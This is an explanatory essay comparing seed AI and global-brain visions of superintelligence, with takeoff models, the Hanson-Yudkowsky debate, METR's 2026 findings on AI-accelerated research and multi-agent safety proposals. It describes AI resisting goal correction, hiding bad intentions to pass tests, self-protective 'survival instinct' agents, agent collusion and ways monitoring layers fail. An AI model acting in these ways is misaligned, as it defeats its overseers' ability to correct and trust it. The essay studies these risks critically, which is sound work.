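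The idea that the internet could become self-aware also came up on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had founded. In January 2006 a member, Michael LaTorra, forwarded the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's essay *When will the Internet become aware of itself?* (2006). LaTorra commented that the idea was not original, though some of the arguments were new to him.

### The two visions compared

| | Seed AI | Global brain |
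| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the intelligence is | In one program | In people, computers and the links between them |
| Where its goals come from | Its programmers | Users' demands, companies' interests and laws |
| What improves, and how fast | The program's own design, perhaps within weeks or hours | Links, software and institutions, over years or decades |
| Who could stop it | Its programmers at first, then perhaps nobody | All its users together, but none of them alone |
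| How it could go wrong | One mistake in its goals affects everything it does | Harmful programs or institutions arise inside it |
| What safety work can come first | Designing and testing the goal system | Setting rules and standards, and correcting them later |

The global brain researchers thought that a well-connected group could be much more intelligent than its members. Yudkowsky replied that people work in groups only because they have no alternative. Human brains are all about the same size and can't share thoughts directly, so a task too big for one brain has to go to several. But nobody would take a task away from one human and give it to ten chimpanzees. A programmer with a fixed amount of computing power can choose between building one large mind and ten small ones, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to assume that the small ones would do better.

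That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a society of minds must be superior, but it doesn't show that one large mind is better. It also doesn't address Heylighen's objection to Goertzel, who was told that any AI would have to get knowledge from the network. A seed AI could perhaps improve its own code without much of that knowledge, but it could not solve most human problems without it.

### How fast

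In his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky gave a simple example of how each improvement could speed up the next. Suppose that researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. If the researchers are themselves AIs running on those computers, they think twice as fast after the first doubling and need only one year for the next. The following doublings take six months, three months, and so on. The total time never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are.

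The example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each takes h times as much work as the one before, then doubling number n takes

2 × (h/2)ⁿ⁻¹ years

| Work compared with the previous doubling (h) | Years for the first four doublings | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same (1) | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Speed grows without limit within 4 years |
| 1.5 times | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | Speed grows without limit within 8 years |
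| 2 times | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 times | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | Progress slows down |

Physical limits would eventually end the growth in the top two rows. The table shows that self-improvement produces an explosion only if the AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder. Nobody knew the value of h in 2001.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), expressed the same idea as a ratio. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement, which he called recalcitrance. A seed AI could add to the effort as it became more capable. Bostrom thought that organisations had high recalcitrance, because enormous effort to improve them raised humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of per cent a year. He thought the internet was easier to improve, but expected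 further improvement to get harder after obvious successes such as email and search engines. And as long as people ran the organisations, everything would happen at the speed of human work. He could not see how better organisations would produce more than a slow rise in intelligence.

Bostrom counted networks among the possible routes to superintelligence. He discussed Vinge's idea that the internet might wake up, and mentioned the objection that a mind is unlikely to appear by chance when engineers find it so hard to build one on purpose. He found another version more plausible, in which many people spend years improving search algorithms, data formats and software agents until the network lacks only one ingredient of a mind, which somebody then supplies. But he pointed out that this is a way of creating artificial general intelligence, so it doesn't count as a separate route. He expected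 better networks to help people solve problems, including the problem of building AI, more than he expected them to become superintelligent themselves.

This assessment has held up well. Language models needed the web's text, but deliberate projects built them. Bostrom's distinction also matters for safety, because if a particular project supplies the last ingredient, somebody has a chance to think about its goals before adding it.

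### One goal system

People often asked Yudkowsky how he would stop a self-modifying AI from changing its goals. He answered that he wouldn't try, because an AI that no longer wanted to be friendly was already a lost cause. He compared a friendly AI to Gandhi, who was free to become evil but didn't, because he cared about people and could see that they would suffer if he did. An AI that judges every change to itself by its present goals will likewise reject changes that would defeat them.

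If this works, safety becomes a design problem. The programmers only have to get one goal system right, and the AI will carry it into every later version of itself. But the AI would preserve a mistaken goal in the same way. Suppose a machine's goal is to produce recordings of laughter, because its designers confused these with happiness. If they try to correct the goal, the machine can predict that the correction would lead to fewer recordings, so it has a reason to resist.

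Yudkowsky's remedy was to make the AI treat its programmers' statements about what is good as evidence rather than as the definition. A builder who sees a staircase leading to a blank wall on a plan checks with the architect before building it. Similarly, the AI would think of its goal as something outside itself that the programmers had described imperfectly. This improves on a fixed goal, but somebody still has to decide what counts as evidence and how much weight it gets, and a mistake there is as hard to correct as a mistake in the goal.

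He divided the work into three problems: making the right decision in a particular case (Friendship content), learning how to make such decisions (acquisition), and wanting to learn (structure). He thought acquisition was probably harder than structure. Experience with language models suggests the opposite, since they learned a great deal about human morality from ordinary text, but making sure they act on it is still difficult.

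The global brain has no goal system that anyone could design in this way. A government can ban a product, a platform can change how it ranks posts, a standards body can rewrite a protocol, and users can switch to something else. This makes intervening much easier, because nobody has to understand the whole network or get everything right at the outset. If one country passes a bad law, others can see the results and avoid it. But each of these actions affects only part of the network, and the rest may work against it, so nobody can decide what the network as a whole will pursue. If a country forces its largest platform to stop promoting angry posts, for example, the angriest users may move to another one.

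### Who could stop it, and how it could go wrong

Heylighen's group relied on users being able to abandon the network, but Yudkowsky thought engineers should assume that nobody could switch a seed AI off. In his example of a toll bridge, a cautious accountant assumes half the expected number of drivers, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. He therefore thought the cautious assumption about a seed AI was that it might become superintelligent in weeks or hours and have its own advanced nanotechnology. It would then have to reach superhuman intelligence without a single mistake that people could not undo.

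Yudkowsky also argued from the size of the stakes. An AI that controls traffic puts a few million lives at risk, and a superintelligent one puts billions at risk. A 0.1% chance of losing 6 billion people is an expected loss of 6 million, about the same as the certain loss of everyone who depends on the traffic system. Yudkowsky wasn't willing to follow the arithmetic strictly, but he thought it showed that people should prepare for the more extreme case. The argument seems to be a sound reason to prepare for a sudden rise to superintelligence, though it provides no evidence that one is likely.

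Defenders of a network can object that Yudkowsky's plan depended entirely on one design. He expected its programmers to make mistakes, including fundamental philosophical ones, and relied on the architecture to correct them. But those programmers also design the architecture, and if it fails there is no second system to fall back on. A society of people and machines makes mistakes all the time, but it usually survives them because it doesn't make the same one everywhere.

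Yudkowsky's best reply was that a network gives no guarantee about the programs that arise in it. A person who trusts in numbers assumes that a majority of AIs would have to agree before anything terrible happened. He thought it more prudent to assume that one unfriendly AI, "possibly among millions", could do severe damage. Suppose that there are a million agents and each has a one-in-a-million chance of turning dangerous in a given year. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

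1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

With ten million agents it is more than 99.99%. A very low failure rate is therefore not enough if a single failure can be catastrophic.

But a dangerous agent doesn't necessarily cause a catastrophe. Every large city has murderers, and the police can usually deal with them because each has only a tiny share of the city's power. The argument is strongest where one agent can do damage out of proportion to its resources, for instance by releasing a virus or copying itself onto thousands of computers. It is also stronger if agents can improve themselves, because one might then gain a large share of the power before the others noticed.

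### Testing beforehand

Yudkowsky wanted to test a seed AI with what he called wisdom tournaments. The programmers would shut down half of the AI's mind, feed it false information, put bugs in its code and switch off its safeguards. If it still made the right decisions, they could have some confidence in how it would behave under better conditions. He thought a sufficiently good Friendly AI would pass moral tests that Gandhi would have failed.

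This approach is sensible for catching accidental faults, but less so for an AI that is trying to pass the test. Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that an AI with bad intentions would succeed in hiding them. On that assumption, one would expect both a friendly AI and a clever unfriendly one to do well in the tournament.

Nobody can hold a similar tournament for the global brain. As Edmonds pointed out, there is only one internet, so people can't break half of it in a laboratory to see how the rest behaves. They can test individual parts, as in the experiments that changed people's social media feeds, but parts that are harmless in isolation may still do harm together. Most safety work on a network therefore has to be continuous, which suits problems that grow slowly and are easy to notice, such as a ranking that makes people angrier every year, but is little use against problems that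 develop within hours.

### Hanson's case for many improvers

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, challenged the idea of a single runaway program in a long exchange with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where "foom" means a sudden takeoff in an AI's intelligence.

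Hanson accepted that growth could become much faster. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers, and every 15 years or so after the Industrial Revolution. Growth became about 250 times faster in the first transition and about 67 times faster in the second, and another jump of that size would mean a doubling every three weeks to three months. But he doubted that one project could start small and overtake the rest of the world combined. Britain gained a lead in the Industrial Revolution, but other countries copied it and traded with it, and no single factory took over the economy.

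Hanson's main reason was that useful knowledge consists of a great many small pieces discovered by different people. He admired Lenat's Cyc for taking this seriously, even though it had not succeeded. If an AI needs a huge amount of such knowledge, a project that develops everything itself will fall behind those that buy, copy and share. This is close to Heylighen's view that intelligence depends on the knowledge in the network, though Hanson's argument came from economics and did not involve a global mind.

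Hanson also gave a historical example. In the 1960s the engineer Douglas Engelbart led a team that built computer tools, including the mouse and an early form of hypertext, partly to make itself better at building tools. The ideas from this self-improving project changed the world, but the team did not take it over. Other people adopted the ideas and made most of the money.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools improved only a small part of the process. The researchers could type and edit faster, but they still did the difficult thinking with the same brains. An AI that rewrote itself would improve the thinking itself, which mattered most. He also argued that a modest change in design can have enormous effects, since human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet humans dominate the planet. And he doubted that AIs with different designs could trade improvements easily,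 because a better way of representing concepts may be useless to a program that represents them differently.

They also disagreed about safety. Hanson preferred to rely on law and trade, which let people with different values live together without first agreeing on the right ones. He warned against treating technology as a winner-take-all war, because that belief gives people a reason to hide their work and rush. Yudkowsky thought that law and trade protect only those who have something to offer or some power to resist, and that people might have neither once a superintelligence exists. Hanson's warning seems right for the years before then, but Yudkowsky seems right that law and trade might not protect people afterward.

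### AI that speeds up AI research

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was using AI to improve AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks that year examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

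Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the figures behind this.

| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate, from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

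METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

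Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that even doubling the rate of progress, which may seem small next to Yudkowsky's weeks or hours, requires a much larger increase in the speed of the researchers. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Suppose computing power and better algorithms each used to contribute 1 unit of progress a year. To double the total from 2 to 4 with no extra growth in computing power, algorithms have to contribute 3. Better algorithms depend on both experiments and researchers' work. If both matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to become 3², or 9, times as fast.

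Cotra put the range at about 4 to 9 times, then raised the estimate to perhaps 10 because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's employees informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. The result is very sensitive to METR's figure. If progress was only 1.4 times as fast, algorithms would have to contribute 1.8 units, and researchers would need to work only about 3.2 times as fast.

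Cotra's point about harder ideas is the same problem as h in the table of doublings. AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year. That is some evidence for a low h, but one year of benchmark scores is not enough to distinguish an explosion from steady progress at a faster pace.

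Yudkowsky was right that AI would help make better AI and that this could start within one project, but he was wrong about what the AI would work on. A seed AI was supposed to read and edit its own program, but a language model's abilities are in billions of numerical weights that nobody can read like source code. Claude can help write training software and run experiments, after which the company trains a new model on a large number of chips. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of this process without people, though researchers reported "signs of life".

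This difference matters for control because people still make decisions between one model and the next, which gives them more than one chance to get the goals right. But Yudkowsky's Gandhi argument no longer applies in its original form. A model doesn't pass on its goals by deciding to keep them, because its successor gets its goals from its own training. If older models do more and more of that training, their faults may end up in the new ones without anyone choosing them.

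The evidence also supports Hanson only in part. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. If that information could have helped them, improvements can move between companies fairly easily, as Hanson expected. But Anthropic chose to keep the improvements to itself, so its rivals did not automatically share in them. This looks more like the race Hanson warned about than the open trade he hoped for.

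Having a designer doesn't make the process easy to stop either. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in September, while METR was still collecting its data, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. A company that slows down alone may simply lose its lead. The users of Heylighen's network face the same difficulty, but a slowdown in seed AI should be easier to arrange because only a few companies would have to agree.

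Outside inspection is another possible safeguard, but METR's experience shows how much it depends on the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but calls it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, while Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. METR saw non-public data before reaching its judgement, but readers could not check most of it. Only Anthropic could decide on redactions, and Bot Mutiny notes METR's own concern that criticising them could affect its future access to AI companies.

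## Later versions: the Global Brain Institute and networks of AI agents

While advocates of seed AI concentrated on a single program, Heylighen kept working on how a network could become intelligent with nobody in charge. The noun experiment had shown that links can improve with use. He now wanted to explain more generally why people who use the internet for their own purposes would help one another.

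### Traces in a shared medium

Heylighen's explanation, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007), was stigmergy, a form of cooperation that biologists first observed in social insects such as termites. One agent changes the shared environment, and the change leads another agent to do something that benefits both. For example, an animal that crosses a field of tall grass flattens some of it. Other animals take the same route because it is easier, and they flatten the grass further until there is a clear path. The animals don't have to intend this or even know that the others exist.

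At first the animals shape the paths. Once the network is complete, each animal changes it very little, but the paths largely determine where the animals go. Heylighen called this the transformation of a medium into a "mediator", and expected it to happen to the internet, which would come to direct people's interactions and "eventually control" them. The FAQ's intelligent web, by contrast, could only give advice.

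Heylighen distinguished between quantitative stigmergy, which ranks options that already exist, and qualitative stigmergy, which creates new ones. Ants rank trails by leaving more scent on the ones that lead to food, and people rank web pages by creating links to them, which Google's PageRank measures. The method he and Bollen had tested on nouns is also quantitative. He noted that nobody had yet applied it to the whole web.

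Heylighen's main example of qualitative stigmergy was Wikipedia. A typical article had a few dozen editors, most of whom had never communicated except by changing each other's text. Because the site keeps every earlier version, anyone can restore a good passage that somebody has deleted. Heylighen therefore thought that good contributions would usually survive and poor ones would disappear, without hierarchical control, a plan or direct communication.

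Wikipedia's editors do coordinate through the text, but the site also has written rules, a discussion page for each article, and administrators who can lock pages and block users. Editors needed these institutions to protect the text from vandals.

Heylighen thought stigmergy avoided the problem of free riders because an agent and its medium need different resources, so they have little reason to compete. But herders who share a pasture also interact through a medium, and a herder gains by adding a cow even though it leaves less grass for the others. Heylighen answered that unsustainable interactions eventually end, which is true, but they may end because the pasture is gone. Stigmergy explains how cooperation can arise without anyone intending it, but not why helpful traces should outnumber harmful ones such as spam.

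### A singularity made of people

Heylighen also argued that a better medium speeds up innovation, which in turn improves the medium. To show where this might lead, he borrowed a model of world population from Korotayev and colleagues. N is the number of people, T is the level of technology, and a, b and c are constants:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

In the first equation, population grows towards bT, the number of people that technology can support. In the second, technology grows faster when there is more of it to build on and more people to invent things. If population stays close to its limit, so that N ≈ bT, the second equation becomes

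dT/dt = bcT²

and its solution is

T = 1 / (bc(t* − t))

which becomes infinite at time t*. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If t* is 80 years away, technology doubles in 40 years, then in 20, then in 10. Yudkowsky's example of AIs that speed up their own research follows the same pattern, with a program in place of humanity.

The model explains over 99% of the variation in world population between 500 BC and 1962. It fails after that because people began to have smaller families. Heylighen suggested that the feedback had moved from the number of people to their health, education and skills, though he admitted that this "human potential" was hard to quantify. He concluded that a singularity might arrive around 2040 and would mark the transition to the global brain.

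There are good reasons to doubt the date. One of the extrapolations he listed, made in 1960, was that world population would become infinite in 2026, so a good fit to past data doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. The date is also hard to reconcile with the S-curve that Heylighen described to Goertzel in 2011.

### Challenges that travel between people

The Global Brain Institute opened in 2012 with Heylighen as director, according to PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain*. It was part of CLEA, an interdisciplinary research centre at the Free University of Brussels. A large donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation made the institute possible.

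The institute's central concept was the challenge, a problem or opportunity that prompts somebody to act. Challenges would pass between agents, which could be people, organisations or machines, whereas in the 1996 plan activation had spread between web pages.

Heylighen, in *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand*, wrote an agent's knowledge as a set of rules such as

tiger → predator, predator → danger, danger → flee

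A demand is a rule whose first half is missing:

? → b

This means "what is needed to achieve b?" To find an answer, the network can work backwards from the demand. Heylighen's example is a person who wants a date and asks a friend, Carl. Carl knows nobody suitable and asks Lisa, who asks Peter, Tom and Beth. The network can also work forwards from an offer, as when Beth introduces a single friend to Lisa, who introduces him to Carl. An agent that can solve only part of a problem passes on the rest, and this continues until further improvement is no longer worthwhile.

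The network learns by strengthening a link whenever an agent benefits from a challenge that arrived through it, as Heylighen explained in *The Global Brain* (2015). If Lisa's suggestions keep working out, Carl's link to her gets stronger and he will ask her sooner next time. This is better than rewarding every click, as the noun experiment did. Links that deliver spam would not get stronger, because the people who receive it don't benefit.

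But benefit is much harder to record than a click, because a person has to report it or a program has to guess it, and either can be wrong. Someone who enjoys a false rumour may well count it as a benefit and so help it spread.

Heylighen wrote in the same summary that the institute was still developing a large-scale simulation of the model, and he gave no results. The noun experiment had problems, but it had at least produced two networks that people could compare.

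He also combined the model with Goertzel's idea of an offer network, an economy that matches offers and demands without money. AI algorithms would search a public database of what each person could provide and what they wanted. Suppose a guitar teacher needs a bicycle repaired, a mechanic wants bread, and a baker wants guitar lessons. No two of them can trade directly, but all three get what they want if a program finds the three-way exchange.

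This was partly meant to address the failure of markets to serve people who have no money. An offer network could also cover things that nobody can buy, such as friendship and democracy. Each demand would have a strength reflecting its relative importance, but somebody would have to set that strength. When people pay a price, they give something up for what they ask for. Without prices, everybody has a reason to describe their own needs as urgent. Heylighen also expected a single system to replace today's commercial platforms, which would give great power to whoever maintained its algorithms.

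### Return to Eden

The most ambitious version of Heylighen's idea is his chapter *Return to Eden?*, which he usually dated to 2014. It appeared in *The End of the Beginning*, a collection edited by Goertzel and the sociologist Ted Goertzel. Heylighen announced in a 2015 email that the book was "finally published" (Heylighen, 2015).

In the abstract of *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, Heylighen (2013) predicted that within a few decades the global brain would acquire practical versions of four divine attributes. It would know everything needed to solve people's problems, be available everywhere, supply any product or service at negligible cost, and aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. He compared the result to a return to the Garden of Eden.

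Heylighen agreed with Vinge that superhuman intelligence was coming, but argued that it would exist across all people and artifacts on the internet rather than in a single AI system. This argument follows from the view of intelligence he had defended against Goertzel. In his 2015 summary, he included "superintelligent robots" among the gloomy predictions that neglect both the promise and the limits of self-organisation.

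He did expect serious problems along the way. In a highly connected world, one failure could set off many others. Psychological "parasites" could spread and make people lose touch with reality. People might lose abilities through a passive, unnatural lifestyle, and rapid change might provoke a conservative backlash. Because nobody could predict the exact effects, he proposed precautions, including a "global immune system".

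The first danger has proved real. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The last item is odder, because the global brain was supposed to adjust to feedback from its users, which includes a backlash. An immune system that treated a backlash as a disease would remove one of the main ways people could correct the network.

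None of the four dangers involves a machine with its own aims. But in the paper on offer and demand, Heylighen wrote that artificial agents programmed only to serve their designers were unlikely to last long in a complex environment without some "survival instinct". If he is right, more and more of the agents left on the network will be ones that protect themselves, which seems at least as serious a danger as a passive lifestyle.

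Heylighen's later definition of the global brain, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Francis Heylighen*, covers "all human and technological agents" that interact through the internet, without specifying how many are human. *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (Heylighen and Wilson, 2021), a discussion between Heylighen and the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, still describes people as the neurons. By then, other researchers were considering networks made up mainly of AI.

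### From AI services to a patchwork AGI

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, set out an early version in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected superintelligent abilities to come from many AI services, each with a limited task, and called the result Comprehensive AI Services. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others would help develop new services. AI could then improve AI through the research process as a whole, without any program rewriting itself.

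This is an alternative to both seed AI and the global brain. A translation service doesn't need long-term goals, so it has less reason to resist being switched off. One objection is that customers may prefer an agent that can do a whole job over a collection of services they have to manage themselves.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind considered the possibility that such agents might together form a general intelligence. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. In their example, a client wants a financial report that no single agent can produce. Agent A asks agent B to search for news and company filings, agent C to extract the figures, and agent D to write code that analyses them. Agent A then combines the results.

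The resemblance to the global brain is strong, but there is little sign of direct influence. Tomašev and colleagues name Drexler's report as a precedent. They cite nothing by Heylighen and no work with "global brain" in its title. The closest connection is an article on decentralised AI by Montes and Goertzel (2019). Much of the argument comes from economics and from philosophical work on how groups such as companies can act as agents.

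The economic part of the argument is that the best model is too expensive for most work. Suppose it costs $1 per task, and a small model that costs $0.05 per task can handle 90 tasks out of 100. Using the best model for all 100 tasks costs $100, while using it only for the ten hard tasks and the small model for the rest costs $14.50. A market will therefore contain many different agents, as well as programs that decide which agent gets which task.

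But this calculation shows only that a group is cheaper. The hard tasks still go to the best model, so the group can do nothing that its best member couldn't. To be more capable than its best member, the group needs something that a single agent lacks, such as access to private data or enough memory for a very long job. The financial report is not a very convincing example, since one agent with a search tool and a way to run code could write it alone.

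Tomašev and colleagues also relied on the limits of single agents, which in 2025 usually could not complete software tasks that took a person three hours. By late 2026, the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The more a single agent can do, the less a group can add, which is close to Yudkowsky's point about ten chimpanzees. But a group of these better agents is also more capable, and more dangerous if it goes wrong.

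People could still be part of the network. Heylighen and Bollen had imagined a web that sends questions to human experts, and a patchwork AGI might likewise call on people for specialist skills or physical tasks. Tomašev and colleagues think the important question is who sets the objectives. If the agents do, and people only complete narrow assignments, the system still counts as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

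They expect it could emerge gradually or suddenly, for instance when somebody introduces a much better program for distributing tasks. It might go unnoticed at first. They propose looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. This is a better test than anything the 2001 workshop produced, because it compares the group's performance with that of its parts.

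### Markets, identities and liability

Testing each agent separately would not make such a network safe. Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), divided the ways groups of agents can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents can collude without communicating, since pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by observing the market. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

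Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade inside a controlled market, connected to the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure only through monitored channels. The market's rules would make harmful behaviour expensive. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95% redundant would pay a high fee, because the redundant text would make searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. Circuit breakers would automatically slow or stop trading if activity surged, as they do on stock exchanges.

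Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would also have to pay a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. An agent that could gain $100 by cheating, for example, would lose both the $100 and the deposit if the overseer caught it, so how well the deposit deters cheating depends on the chance of detection.

| Chance of detection | Deposit needed to make cheating unprofitable |
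| --- | --- |
| 50% | More than $100 |
| 20% | More than $400 |
| 1% | More than $9,900 |

Deposits therefore protect well against cheating that is fairly easy to detect. To work against a clever agent that leaves few traces, they would have to be so large that small firms could not take part.

Reputation and deposits also require agents to have lasting identities, because otherwise an agent with a bad record could return under a new name. Each agent would need a cryptographic identifier in a central register, tied to the verified legal identity of its owner, and the same would apply to any agents it helped to create. Owners would therefore be identifiable, whereas Heylighen had wanted the network to learn from people without knowing who they were.

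Even with good records, it may be hard to say who is responsible when twenty agents each contribute a little to a disaster. Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from corporate law, which can hold a company liable as a single entity. But a company has a registered name and assets that a court can seize, while a group of agents may exist for ten minutes and have twenty owners in different countries. Compulsory insurance would help because victims could receive compensation before anyone settled who was to blame, and insurers would charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them.

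The proposal has many other layers, including human overseers and software that looks for tightly connected groups of agents. If four safeguards each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are independent, only one attack in 10,000 gets past all of them. But the failures may not be independent, because one trick might fool all the agents and AI overseers if they run on the same model. Tomašev and colleagues make independence a condition of their plan, but they also expect that many agents may be copies of a single model.

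Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions between agents more easily than the inside of one mind. This is plausible as long as the agents stay in the market. The plan also depends on a central authority to run the registers and enforce the rules, and they acknowledge that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might capture that authority.

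### Moltbook

A large population of agents appeared on the open internet only weeks later, when Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there, and each has a reputation score, called karma, that can rise or fall. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), they also work elsewhere as personal assistants and coding tools, and can choose whether to link their accounts to a human operator. This optional link falls far short of the verified ownership that Tomašev and colleagues recommend.

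Moltbook is also a nearly pure case of stigmergy. Votes rank posts, and each new post gives other agents something to respond to. If Heylighen was right that any medium that can accumulate its users' changes tends to become a mediator, some useful coordination should develop there.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyses the site's first eight months, in which about 185,000 active agents wrote over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. The agents showed many of the same statistical regularities as people in online communities, along with some patterns of their own. The site's homepage had advertised more than 2.8 million registered agents, so by that count only about one in fifteen was active.

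It is also unclear how much of the behaviour came from the agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as a society with no human users in the loop. But *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, investigated several viral posts behind headlines about AI consciousness. Some came from human marketing accounts, and others had never appeared on the site.

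Even genuine posts are weak evidence of collective intelligence. The agents in the 2001 web simulation were also active, but they did not use their more intelligent options. Human-like patterns of activity might mean that language-model agents are cooperating, or only that models trained on human conversations write like people in online forums.

A better experiment would give the agents problems with answers that are easy to check, and compare the group with the same number of agents working separately. The comparison matters because numbers help even without any interaction. If one agent solves a problem 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent agents solves it is

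1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

A group of ten that talked to each other and succeeded 85% of the time would look far more intelligent than any of its members, but the group would have done slightly better without talking.
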